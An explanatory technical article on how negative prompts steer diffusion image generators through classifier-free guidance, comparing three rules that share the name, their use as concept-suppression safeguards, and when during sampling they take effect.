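# Negative prompting in diffusion models: how it steers sampling and where it fails as a safeguard

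## How a diffusion model is guided by text

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and FLUX work this way, and users steer them with a prompt, a written description of the picture they want. Many of these systems also accept a negative prompt, a second text that names flaws or objects the picture should leave out. Researchers have studied negative prompts as a safeguard against nudity, violence and imitations of artists' styles. Negative prompts work through classifier-free guidance, the technique that makes an image follow its ordinary prompt.

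### Adding noise and removing it

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with real images and a forward process that buries each of them in Gaussian noise over T steps (they used 1,000). Step t shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance β_t, which grew in their experiments from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Since sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write α_t for 1 − β_t and ᾱ_t for the product of all the α's up to step t. The noisy image at step t is then

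x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image and ε is a draw of standard Gaussian noise, one number for every value in the image. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the picture fades out while the noise fades in.

The network learns to recover ε. Each round of training picks an image, a random step and a random ε, builds x_t from them, and gives x_t and t to the network. The network returns a noise prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared difference between the prediction and the true ε. Other targets are possible, such as the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ho and his co-authors reached an FID of 3.17 with noise prediction and this plain squared error, against 13.22 for their best version that predicted the mean. (FID measures how far a set of generated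 images departs from a reference set; lower is better.)

To make a new picture, the sampler runs the other way. This reverse process starts from pure noise, x_T, and repeats one update until t reaches zero:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

The expression in brackets subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, and the factor in front rescales the result. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t, at every step except the final one.

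Every noise prediction also implies a guess at the finished picture. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

which the sampler can compute at any step, however noisy x_t still is. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) makes the link to sampling explicit: one update amounts to guessing the clean image and then drawing a slightly less noisy image that fits the guess. When Ho and colleagues printed these guesses over the course of a run, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

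The noise prediction has another reading, and guidance depends on it. Let p_t(x) be the probability density of noisy images at step t. Its score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which a small change to the image raises its log density fastest. If the clean image x_0 were known, x_t would follow a Gaussian centred on √ᾱ_t · x_0, and the gradient of that Gaussian's log density comes to −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t). The network does not have x_0. Under squared error its best answer is the average noise over all the clean images that could have led to x_t, and the same average turns the gradient for one image into the score of the whole distribution. Hence the relation, which Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give in this form:

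∇ log p_t(x) ≈ −ε_θ(x, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The minus sign has a plain meaning. Noise points away from likely images, so subtracting it moves towards them.

### From a prompt to an embedding

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. Noise is added to and removed from the latent, and a decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The formulas stay the same, except that x_t now stands for a noisy latent.

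A text encoder splits the prompt into M tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector of d numbers for each. These M vectors form the prompt embedding. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses a fixed encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*. The denoising network takes in the embedding through cross-attention layers. At each location in the latent, such a layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token. The closer the match, the more that token's value vector counts in a weighted average, which the network uses in its later computation. A change in the wording therefore changes the noise prediction at every step, but only to the extent that it changes the embedding. Koulischer and colleagues point out that CLIP handles negation poorly, so that a request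 for a man "without a mustache" almost always produces a man with one.

The same network also has to work without a prompt. During training, developers replace the captions of a random share of the images with an empty one, so the network learns to predict the noise both in images that fit a given caption and in images of any kind. Its output is called ε_p when the input is the user's prompt and ε_∅, the unconditional prediction, when the prompt is empty. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) tried dropping the condition 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two lower rates did about equally well and 50 per cent did consistently worse, which led them to conclude that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. The model card on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page lists a rate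 of 10 per cent for versions 1-3 and 1-4, chosen to improve guidance. Developers usually train with an empty condition, but this may not be necessary. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proposes a variant of guidance that does without it and reports matching results.

### Classifier-free guidance

If a sampler uses only ε_p at every step, the images tend to follow the prompt loosely. The first successful remedy relied on a second network. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol showed in 2021 that image quality improves if the sampler adds the gradient of a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that the noisy image x meets the condition c. Ho and Salimans objected that the classifier must handle heavily noised images, so developers have to train their own instead of using an off-the-shelf one. They added that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier,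 which casts some doubt on good scores from quality measures that are themselves based on classifiers.

Their way round it uses Bayes' rule, which expresses the classifier through the two distributions that the diffusion model already covers:

p_t(c|x) = p_t(x|c) · p(c) / p_t(x)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x. The term p(c) does not depend on x and drops out:

∇ log p_t(c|x) = ∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x)

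The classifier's gradient is thus the difference between the score with the prompt and the score without it. Now suppose that the sampler should favour images in which the condition is easy to recognise. It can aim at a density proportional to p_t(x) · p_t(c|x)^s, where s = 1 gives back the ordinary conditional distribution p_t(x|c) and a larger s gives the classifier more say. The score of this sharpened density is

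∇ log p_t(x) + s · (∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x))

Each score equals a noise prediction times −1/√(1 − ᾱ_t). That factor is common to all the terms, so it cancels, and what remains is the rule for classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅)

The sampler replaces ε_θ in the update above with ε̂. The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it goes past that prediction along the line from ε_∅ through ε_p. Users of Stable Diffusion often set s to about 7.5. Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w)ε_p − wε_∅, so their weight w is s − 1, which is easy to miss when comparing published settings. Each step now takes two passes through the network, one for each prediction.

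The derivation assumes exact scores, but a trained network only estimates them. Ho and Salimans point out that a network's output need not be the gradient of any density, so the difference ε_p − ε_∅ is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. They also note that a classifier obtained by Bayes' rule from an imperfect model is not guaranteed to work well. The support for the rule comes from experiments, and practitioners likewise choose s by trial.

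In their discussion, Ho and Salimans describe the rule as raising the sample's likelihood given the condition while lowering its unconditional likelihood. The term −wε_∅, a score with a minus sign, lowers the unconditional likelihood. They believed that nobody had yet explored such a term and remarked that it "may find uses in other applications", of which negative prompting is one.

### One step in numbers

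A two-component example with invented numbers shows what the scale does. The noisy "image" is x_t = (0.1, 0.3) at a step where ᾱ_t = 0.64 and α_t = 0.96, so √ᾱ_t = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) = 0.6. The unconditional prediction is ε_∅ = (0.3, 0.1) and the prompted one is ε_p = (0.5, 0.0). Guidance multiplies the difference between them, ε_p − ε_∅ = (0.2, −0.1).

At s = 1 the guided prediction is (0.3, 0.1) + (0.2, −0.1) = (0.5, 0.0), which is ε_p. At s = 7.5 it is (0.3, 0.1) + (1.5, −0.75) = (1.8, −0.65). Putting these into the formulas for the finished image and for the next step gives:

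| Scale | Guided prediction ε̂ | Estimate of the finished image x̂_0 | Next image, before fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | (0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.08, 0.30) |
| s = 1 | (0.5, 0.0) | (−0.25, 0.375) | (0.07, 0.31) |
| s = 7.5 | (1.8, −0.65) | (−1.225, 0.8625) | (−0.02, 0.35) |

One update moves the image only a little, even at the high scale, but the implied finished picture moves a long way. The sampler will keep pushing in a similar direction at later steps as long as the two predictions differ in the same way. The guided prediction at s = 7.5 is nearly four times as long as ε_p and about six times as long as ε_∅. It lies well outside the segment between those two vectors, at a point the network was not trained to output for this x_t.

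### What a high scale costs

Stronger guidance first reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. As guidance grows, each class moves away from its neighbours and most of its probability gathers in a smaller region. Their ImageNet models show a similar effect. At 128 × 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, the FID was 7.27 without guidance, fell to 2.43 at s = 1.3, and then climbed to 21.53 at s = 5. Over the whole range, the Inception score, which rewards pictures that a classifier recognises with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. Above s = 1.3, single images became more typical of their class while the set as a whole drifted away from the real photographs. The paper's text describes FID as decreasing with stronger guidance, but its tables show it increasing from s = 1.3 upwards. A scale of 7.5 is higher than any in these tests,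 but the models were conditioned on class labels, so the figures do not carry over directly to text.

*CFG-Zero* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with and without guidance on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Guidance raised precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, from 0.67 to 0.81. It lowered recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover, from 0.67 to 0.59.

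Strong guidance can also saturate colours. Ho and Salimans noticed this in their samples at s = 4, and Fan and colleagues list over-saturation among the effects of too high a scale. A plausible cause is that guidance pushes pixel values out of range. Pixel models commonly scale brightness to run from −1 to 1, but in the worked example the estimate for one component at s = 7.5 was −1.225, which can only come out as the extreme of its colour channel.

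### Models that predict a velocity

Newer generators often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. *ConceptAttention* (2025) notes that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are both of this type. In the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix image and noise along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, and train the network to output the velocity along that line, v = ε − x_0. The sampler follows this velocity backwards from noise to image. At a given z_t, a velocity prediction can be converted to a noise prediction by ε = z_t + (1 − t)v, so guiding the velocities with v_∅ + s(v_p − v_∅) gives the same result as guiding the corresponding noise predictions with the rule above. Fan and colleagues applied the velocity version to Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion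 3.5 and FLUX. They warn that it may give different results on FLUX, because its developers had already distilled guidance into the network, so that a single pass imitates a guided prediction.

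## Three rules that share the name negative prompting

Because text encoders handle negation poorly, image generators need a separate way to leave things out. In Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *How does negative prompt work?*, adding "without mustache" to a prompt for a portrait of a man made the mustaches more prominent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while entering "mustache" as a negative prompt removed them. The tutorial's author suspects that cross-attention fails to connect "without" with "mustache". Midjourney has also warned its users that asking for a still life "without any fruit" makes fruit more likely.

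*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) also reports that a prompt for a scientist who is not wearing glasses produces glasses more often than a prompt for "a scientist". Guo and Du point to the embeddings, which can be very close for "a dog running" and "a dog not running". The denoising network receives the prompt only as an embedding, so it cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. A better encoder helps somewhat. Guo and Du cite NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to handle negation. Its Neg Score measures whether an image keeps the main subject and omits the negated object. Using NegationCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL raised the score, but not to 0.5. Every other text encoder would need its own retraining, and the method does not transfer easily to T5, a language model that encodes prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

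### From a logical NOT to a second text box

The alternative is to leave the encoder unchanged and express the negation in the sampler. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, did this by treating a diffusion model as an energy-based model, in which the density of an image x is proportional to e^(−E(x)) for some energy function E. Multiplying two such densities adds their energies, and adding energies amounts to adding noise predictions, so concepts can be combined by arithmetic on the predictions. Liu and colleagues defined two operators, AND and NOT. For AND, the sampler adds one guidance term, s(ε_i − ε_∅), for each wanted concept. With a single concept, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance.

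NOT is harder to define. Liu and colleagues remark that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" but could equally be random noise. They therefore always pair the unwanted concept with a wanted one, which keeps the picture realistic. Write y for the wanted concept and c for the unwanted one. Their target is

p(x | y, not c) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x) / p(c|x)

By Bayes' rule p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)/p(x), and p(c|x) to p(x|c)/p(x). The two factors of 1/p(x) cancel:

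p(x | y, not c) ∝ p(x) · p(x|y) / p(x|c)

Taking the score, translating it into noise predictions and giving the difference a weight s leads to

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_n)

where ε_n is the noise prediction for the unwanted concept. This is the unconditional-anchored rule.

In their derivation, Liu and colleagues divide by p(c|x) instead of using 1 − p(c|x), the probability that an image does not show c. As a result, an image with a 0.1 per cent chance of showing the concept counts ten times as much as one with a 1 per cent chance, although both are almost certainly free of it.

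Their experiments covered pre-trained models, including Stable Diffusion, and models trained on faces and on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple coloured shapes. The main result is an accuracy 24.02 per cent above the best competitor when composing three CLEVR objects at given positions. This task tests AND, so the result is little evidence of how well NOT works.

Stable Diffusion users got negative prompts by a simpler method, through interfaces that hobbyists wrote for the model in 2022. The developer of the AUTOMATIC1111 web interface describes the change in a wiki page, available in a machine-made Chinese translation, *否定提示* ("Negative prompt"). As far as he knows, he was the first to use the method. The program already encoded an empty string for the unconditional prediction at every step. He replaced that string with the user's negative prompt and left the sampler unchanged.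 In his example, the prompt asks for a castle in a forest and the negative prompt is "grainy, fog". The sampler compares the image denoised towards the castle with the image denoised towards grain and fog, then moves towards the castle and away from the grain and fog.

The wiki gives this explanation without deriving it or mentioning composable diffusion. It also says that the feature became very popular for removing common deformities such as extra limbs, and that it doesn't use any of the ordinary prompt's 75 tokens. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) credits the idea to a writer named Woolf in 2023, but users were already experimenting with negative prompts when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022.

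### The algebra

Replacing the empty string changes both places where ε_∅ stood in the guidance formula. The result is the plain rule:

ε̂ = ε_n + s(ε_p − ε_n)

The sign-flipped rule has a different form. It takes ordinary guidance towards the unwanted concept and reverses the sign, with a weight λ of its own:

ε̂ = ε_∅ − λ(ε_n − ε_∅)  or  ε̂ = ε_p − λ(ε_n − ε_∅)

The vector ε_n − ε_∅ is the concept direction, which points from the unconditional prediction towards the unwanted concept. Written in terms of this vector, the rules become easy to compare. Multiplying out the plain rule gives

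ε_n + s(ε_p − ε_n) = s·ε_p − (s − 1)·ε_n

Now measure both predictions from ε_∅, replacing ε_p with ε_∅ + (ε_p − ε_∅) and ε_n with ε_∅ + (ε_n − ε_∅). The loose ε_∅ terms add up to s − (s − 1) = 1, so

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅) − (s − 1)(ε_n − ε_∅)

The first two terms are ordinary guidance, and the negative prompt appears only in the last. The same steps turn the anchored rule into ordinary guidance minus s(ε_n − ε_∅).

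| Rule | Formula | Weight on ε_p − ε_∅ | Weight on the concept direction | Network evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅) | s | 0 | 2 |
| Plain | ε_n + s(ε_p − ε_n) | s | −(s − 1) | 2 |
| Unconditional-anchored | ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_n) | s | −s | 3 |
| Sign-flipped, from the unconditional prediction | ε_∅ − λ(ε_n − ε_∅) | 0 | −λ | 2 |
| Sign-flipped, from the prompted prediction | ε_p − λ(ε_n − ε_∅) | 1 | −λ | 3 |

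Under the plain rule, the guidance scale s determines how strongly sampling is pushed away from the concept. A user who wants a stronger negative prompt has to raise s, which also exaggerates the ordinary prompt and, at high values, reduces variety and saturates colours. Lowering s weakens the push faster than it weakens the prompt. At s = 2 the concept direction has half the weight of the prompt, and at s = 1 its weight is zero, so the sampler uses ε_p unchanged and the negative prompt has no effect.

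The anchored rule subtracts the concept direction with a weight of s, while the plain rule uses a weight of s − 1. The difference is small at s = 7.5, where the weights are 7.5 and 6.5, but at s = 1 the plain rule doesn't push away from the concept at all. The rules also differ when the prompted prediction approaches the negative prompt's prediction, ε_n. In that case the plain rule returns ε_n and the anchored rule returns the unconditional prediction.

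The anchored rule takes more computation than the plain rule. In the plain rule ε_∅ cancels, so a sampler makes two passes through the network per step, the same as for ordinary guidance. This is why a negative prompt adds no load, as stated in the wiki. Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes three predictions per step. Over 30 steps, the setting in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, that comes to 90 evaluations instead of 60.

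### The same vectors under each rule

Suppose each prediction has two components, with ε_∅ = (0, 0), ε_p = (1, 0.4) and ε_n = (0, 1). The second component represents the unwanted concept. The prompt's prediction includes some of it (0.4), much as the prompt "a man" may produce a mustache. The first component represents everything else in the prompt, which the negative prompt does not affect.

At s = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 7.5 × (1, 0.4) = (7.5, 3), which amplifies the concept along with the rest of the prompt. Both negative rules multiply the difference ε_p − ε_n = (1, −0.6) by 7.5 to get (7.5, −4.5). The anchored rule adds this to (0, 0), which leaves it at (7.5, −4.5). The plain rule adds it to (0, 1) and gets (7.5, −3.5).

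| Guidance scale | Ordinary guidance | Plain rule | Unconditional-anchored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.4) | (1, −0.6) |
| s = 2 | (2, 0.8) | (2, −0.2) | (2, −1.2) |
| s = 7.5 | (7.5, 3) | (7.5, −3.5) | (7.5, −4.5) |

At the usual scale of s = 7.5, both negative rules push the second component well past zero. A weight of 3 on the concept direction would cancel the concept exactly, but neither rule lets the user choose that weight at this scale. The plain rule reaches zero only at s ≈ 1.67, where the pull towards the rest of the prompt is weak.

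The sign-flipped rule does let the user choose the weight, λ. With λ = 6.5, the weight that the plain rule applies at s = 7.5, it gives (0, −6.5) when it starts from the unconditional prediction and (1, −6.1) when it starts from the prompted one. In both versions, the push against the concept is much stronger than the pull towards the prompt, because neither version as written amplifies the prompt's effect.

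### Which rule a paper means

Most papers on image generation use "negative prompting" to mean the plain rule. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call it "standard negative prompting", and Guo and Du describe it as the common implementation. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* defines negative prompts the same way, as text that replaces the empty string. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) treats the rule as classifier-free guidance and writes it as ε_p + φ(ε_p − ε_n). This is the plain rule with s = 1 + φ, so a published φ of 6.5 corresponds to a guidance scale of 7.5. Liu and colleagues call the anchored rule "concept negation". Jain and colleagues adopted it from them as a defence and call it "unconditional-anchored negative prompting".

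Other papers on safety use "negative prompting" for the sign-flipped rule. Koulischer and colleagues define "Negative Prompting" as the version that starts from the unconditional prediction. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) use the term for the version that starts from ε_p, with a fixed λ at every step. In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) call the rule "sign-flipped CFG" to avoid the clash, and mention that earlier work analysed it as standard negative prompting.

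Koulischer and colleagues' use of the name matches the plain rule only when the user's prompt is empty. Then ε_p = ε_∅, and the plain rule becomes ε_∅ − (s − 1)(ε_n − ε_∅), which is the sign-flipped rule with λ = s − 1. With a non-empty prompt the rules differ, as the vectors above show. To assess a claim that a new method beats "negative prompting", readers therefore need to know which equation the baseline used, because it may not be the rule behind the second text box in a Stable Diffusion interface.

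### Filters, classifiers and erased concepts

Operators of image generators can also suppress a concept with a prompt filter, which checks the user's text before sampling starts, or an output classifier, which checks the finished image. Each allows or blocks what it checks, and neither changes how the model samples. A negative prompt changes only the noise predictions that lead to the image, so every request still yields one.

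Midjourney users list unwanted items after the parameter --no, and a moderation filter checks the same words. According to Midjourney's *No*, the filter processes each word separately, so "--no modern clothing" is treated as "no modern" and "no clothing" and may trigger a warning. The company advises users to describe the clothing they want instead.

Developers can also change the network itself so that it no longer produces the concept. Some methods fine-tune the weights. ESD trains the network with negative guidance, so that it steers away from the concept without needing a negative prompt in every run. Another method trains the network to treat the unwanted concept like a more generic one. Other methods, such as UCE and RECE, use a closed-form formula instead of training to calculate new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers.

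Jain and colleagues object that changing the weights usually requires collecting prompts or images for each concept, can damage unrelated concepts, and is hard to undo after release. Koulischer and colleagues also consider preserving everything else the hardest part of fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues accept that fine-tuning methods are robust but criticize how much computation they need, and cite a finding that editing the weights can still lower image quality.

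A negative prompt avoids these drawbacks, and an operator can change it from one image to the next. On a hosted service, the operator can add it where users can't change it. It protects much less when the weights are downloadable, because anyone who runs the model can leave the negative prompt empty. Changes to the weights are included in every copy, but Jain and colleagues list several attacks that use adversarial prompts to get around erasure without retraining the model.

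### Models that run in a few steps

Many newer models, such as FLUX Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and SDXL Lightning, generate images in one to eight steps. They are trained by distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower one. Guo and Du explain that such models usually run with guidance switched off, which some software records as a scale of 0 and other software as a scale of 1. The sampler then uses ε_p alone, as in the plain rule at s = 1, and the negative prompt has no weight.

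Models with guidance distilled into them have the same limitation even if they take more steps. The network makes only one pass per step, so there is no second prediction to steer away from. Runware, a company that hosts image models, warns in its documentation that its interface accepts a negative prompt for models like FLUX but the prompt has no effect on the image.

Turning guidance back on does not solve the problem. Guo and Du tried a scale of 2.8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps, using a prompt that described a capybara in a Canadian winter and the negative prompt "snow". The picture blended the two unnaturally and was heavily over-saturated. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) offers an explanation. An ordinary sampler corrects the picture many times, and each new pair of predictions starts from an image that the previous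 correction has already changed. With a single step, the two predictions arise independently and no later step can correct their combination, which is something like an overlay of two pictures.

That paper, from December 2024, moves the subtraction inside the network, to the attention layers where text influences the image. Its method, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), computes one attention output for the prompt, Z₊, and one for the negative prompt, Z₋, and passes on

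Z = Z₊ − αZ₋

with α usually between 0 and 1. Since the change happens in intermediate layers, the rest of the network can still turn the result into a coherent picture. *Normalized Attention Guidance*, published in May 2025, extrapolates instead:

Z̃ = Z₊ + φ(Z₊ − Z₋)

It then limits the length of Z̃ relative to Z₊ and blends the result with Z₊, which keeps the values close to those that occurred in training. The extrapolation has the same form as the plain rule and also couples the effects of the two prompts. Guo and Du point out that pushing harder away from the negative prompt also pulls harder towards the prompt. They add that tight limits on the length reduce the effect of the negative prompt.

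Their own method, Value Sign Flip (VSF), makes the push depend on the image. It puts the tokens of both prompts into one list for the attention layer and multiplies the negative prompt's values by −α, while leaving its keys unchanged so that they still match the unwanted content:

Z = softmax(Q[K₊, K₋]ᵀ/√d) · [V₊, −αV₋]

Q holds the queries from the image patches, K and V hold the keys and values of the two prompts, and d is the length of a key vector. The softmax divides each patch's attention among all the tokens. At α = 1, a patch with 5 per cent of its attention on the negative prompt receives 0.95·Z₊ − 0.05·Z₋, and one with 40 per cent receives 0.6·Z₊ − 0.4·Z₋. The push away from the negative prompt is therefore strongest where the unwanted object is starting to appear, and it also varies between layers and steps.

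Stable Diffusion 3.5's attention layers process image and text tokens in a single sequence, so flipped values would also affect the text tokens. Guo and Du therefore keep an unflipped copy of the negative prompt for the text tokens and let only the image tokens attend to the flipped one. They also remove the padding tokens that fill up short prompts, because flipping them lowered quality.

Guo and Du tested VSF on 200 pairs of prompts written by ChatGPT o3, in which the unwanted item is usually an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bike. They ran each pair with two random seeds, and Llama 4 Maverick judged whether the main object was present and the unwanted part absent. They report that VSF followed negative prompts better than the two earlier attention methods and better than the full, slower Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with ordinary guidance. The ranking is provisional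 because Guo and Du used their own prompt set and had to rebuild NASA, whose code was not public, and because *Normalized Attention Guidance* aims mainly at image quality.

### Which generators accept a negative prompt

Support for negative prompts varies by company. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* lists the negative prompt as an optional field in requests to Google's Imagen models. Midjourney offers --no and equates it with giving part of a prompt a weight of −0.5. According to Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights*, users can also set weights directly, as long as the weights add up to a positive number. For example, a still life at 1 with fruit at −0.5 is allowed, but changing fruit to −2 causes an error. Midjourney's pages give no sampling formula, so readers cannot tell from them which of the three rules it uses, if any. *AI Image Generation*, an independent guide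 that relays Midjourney's compatibility chart, lists --no for versions 8.1 and 8.2 but no multi-prompts. If that is right, users of those versions can name what they do not want but can no longer adjust how strongly the model avoids it.

FLUX.2 does not support negative prompts, according to Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, and the company's FLUX 3 Image has no field for one. Black Forest Labs' prompting guide tells users to describe what should fill the space instead, for example "an empty promenade" in place of "no crowds". When editing an existing picture, a direct instruction such as "Remove the cat from the sofa" does work. Describing the scene positively is reasonable advice for someone who wants an empty promenade, but it doesn't help an operator keep a concept out of other people's pictures, because those people write the prompts.

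## When during sampling a negative prompt takes effect

The plain rule uses the same formula at every step, but ε_n depends on both the noisy image and the negative prompt, so the negative prompt's effect changes as the image forms. Yuanhao Ban and five co-authors traced these changes in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* by running Stable Diffusion 2 with the plain rule for 30 sampling steps, of which step 1 is the noisiest.

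### The delay

Ban and colleagues gathered the cross-attention scores for each word from several layers, resized them to match, and averaged them into one heat map. They made a separate map for each step to see when the attention for a word first settles on the right part of the picture.

In one example, "glasses" appears in the ordinary prompt for one portrait of a woman and in the negative prompt for another. Cross-attention for the word concentrates on the woman's head within the first four steps when it is in the ordinary prompt, but not until step 8 when it is in the negative prompt. When the adjective "rusty" is the negative prompt for a picture of a coin, its cross-attention concentrates on the coin only after the coin has appeared.

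Ban and his co-authors attribute the delay to the separate passes for the two prompts, which exchange no information until the sampler subtracts one prediction from the other. The negative prompt "glasses" does not mention a woman, so its pass can place the glasses correctly only after a face has begun to form in the noisy image.

To measure the delay over more prompts, they compared the attention on the negative word with the attention on the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses":

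r_t = Σ_k ‖F_k(negative word)‖ / Σ_k ‖F_k(related word)‖

Here F_k is the heat map from layer k at step t, and ‖·‖ is its overall magnitude. They used ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio starts near 1, peaks at step 5 and then falls. In their interpretation, the negative pass first generates its own object near the middle of the picture regardless of the ordinary prompt, follows the layout produced by the ordinary prompt by step 5, and then has less to respond to as the object fades. For adjectives, the ratio starts below 1, rises between steps 5 and 10 as the object becomes clear, and then levels off.

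The ratio measures how strong the attention is, but not how it affects the image. A falling curve is consistent with the removal of an object, but the curve would also fall if attention to the word "woman" grew.

Ban and colleagues propose that removal works by cancellation, in which both predictions contain the object in the same place and the subtraction removes it. In their successful potted-plant example, the negative prompt's attention reaches the plant between steps 4 and 7. In the failed example, it arrives at step 8, when the plant is nearly complete, and only fine details change. Under the plain rule, the negative prediction also has to contain more of the plant than the prompted one. At s = 7.5, the prompted prediction has a weight of 7.5 and the negative one 6.5, so the negative one needs about 15 per cent more of the plant for the two to cancel.

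### How an early negative prompt can produce the object

In the same experiments, Ban and colleagues found an effect they call reverse activation. They took a prompt that produced no glasses and applied "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps, and the finished picture contained glasses. When they kept the negative prompt on for longer, the glasses did not appear.

Their explanation again treats the model as energy-based, so likely images, such as a clear sky or a sharp picture of the Eiffel Tower, have low energy. A blurred outline of a tower is rare in the training data, so it has high energy and forms a barrier between the clear sky and the sharp tower. If the prompt does not mention a tower, sampling normally stays on the clear-sky side of the barrier.

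A negative prompt for "tower" subtracts tower-like features from that sky. On a uniform background, this leaves a tower-shaped pattern, just as adding a tower shape would. The network pulls every noisy image towards a plausible one, and the nearest plausible image may now contain a tower. The prompted prediction ε_p then gains a component towards the unwanted object, which is called the inducing effect.

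While the negative prompt stays on, its push outweighs that component. If the user removes the negative prompt after a few steps, its push disappears, but ε_p continues in roughly the same direction. This persistence, called the momentum effect, can carry the image over the barrier.

In an invented example, the negative prediction has a component of 1 towards the object, with all components measured from the unconditional prediction. If the object's component in ε_p is a, the plain rule at s = 7.5 gives the object a total of 7.5a − 6.5.

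| Stage | a | Negative prompt | Total towards the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | on | −6.5 |
| After a few steps of induction | 0.3 | on | −4.25 |
| Negative prompt removed | 0.3 | off | +2.25 |

To test the inducing effect, Ban and colleagues ran five prompt pairs with ten seeds each, once with the negative prompt applied and once with its prediction computed at every step but not used. The projection of ε_p onto ε_n was larger when the negative prompt was applied, as they expected. To test the momentum effect, they measured the cosine similarity between predictions at successive steps and found values of up to 99.5 per cent over the first 25 steps.

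Neither measurement isolates the unwanted object. All the predictions at a given step estimate the same noise, so they largely agree regardless of the prompt, and successive noisy images also share much of their noise. Similarity between steps would therefore be high even if the small part of the prediction that concerns the object changed direction. Projecting onto the concept direction, ε_n − ε_∅, would have been a more sensitive test. The paper shows reverse activation in two examples and does not report how often it occurs.

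*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the inducing effect to push sampling towards unusual pictures and the momentum effect to keep it there.

### Applying the prompt only in the middle steps

Applying a negative prompt early can also change parts of the picture unrelated to the object it names. During the first steps, the negative pass generates the object without regard to the scene, so subtracting its prediction disturbs those parts too. The layout takes shape in these same steps, so the finished background can look quite different from the one the ordinary prompt alone would have produced.

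To find the best time to start negative prompting, Ban and colleagues counted, for each starting step, how many consecutive steps it took to remove the object. In one case, starting at step 1 took about ten steps and starting at step 6 took about four. Both runs removed the object by about step 9 or 10, so negative prompting during the first five steps seems to have contributed almost nothing. Starting at about step 11 or later was too late, because the object's shape was already settled. They chose steps 5 to 15 as the default period for negative prompting.

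Experiments on newer models also suggest that guidance must be applied early to take effect. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) studies a method that strengthens guidance through the attention layers, without negative prompts. The layout settled within the first 13 of 28 steps on FLUX.1-Dev and within the first two of four on FLUX.2-4B. Guidance applied only after those points did not change the course of sampling.

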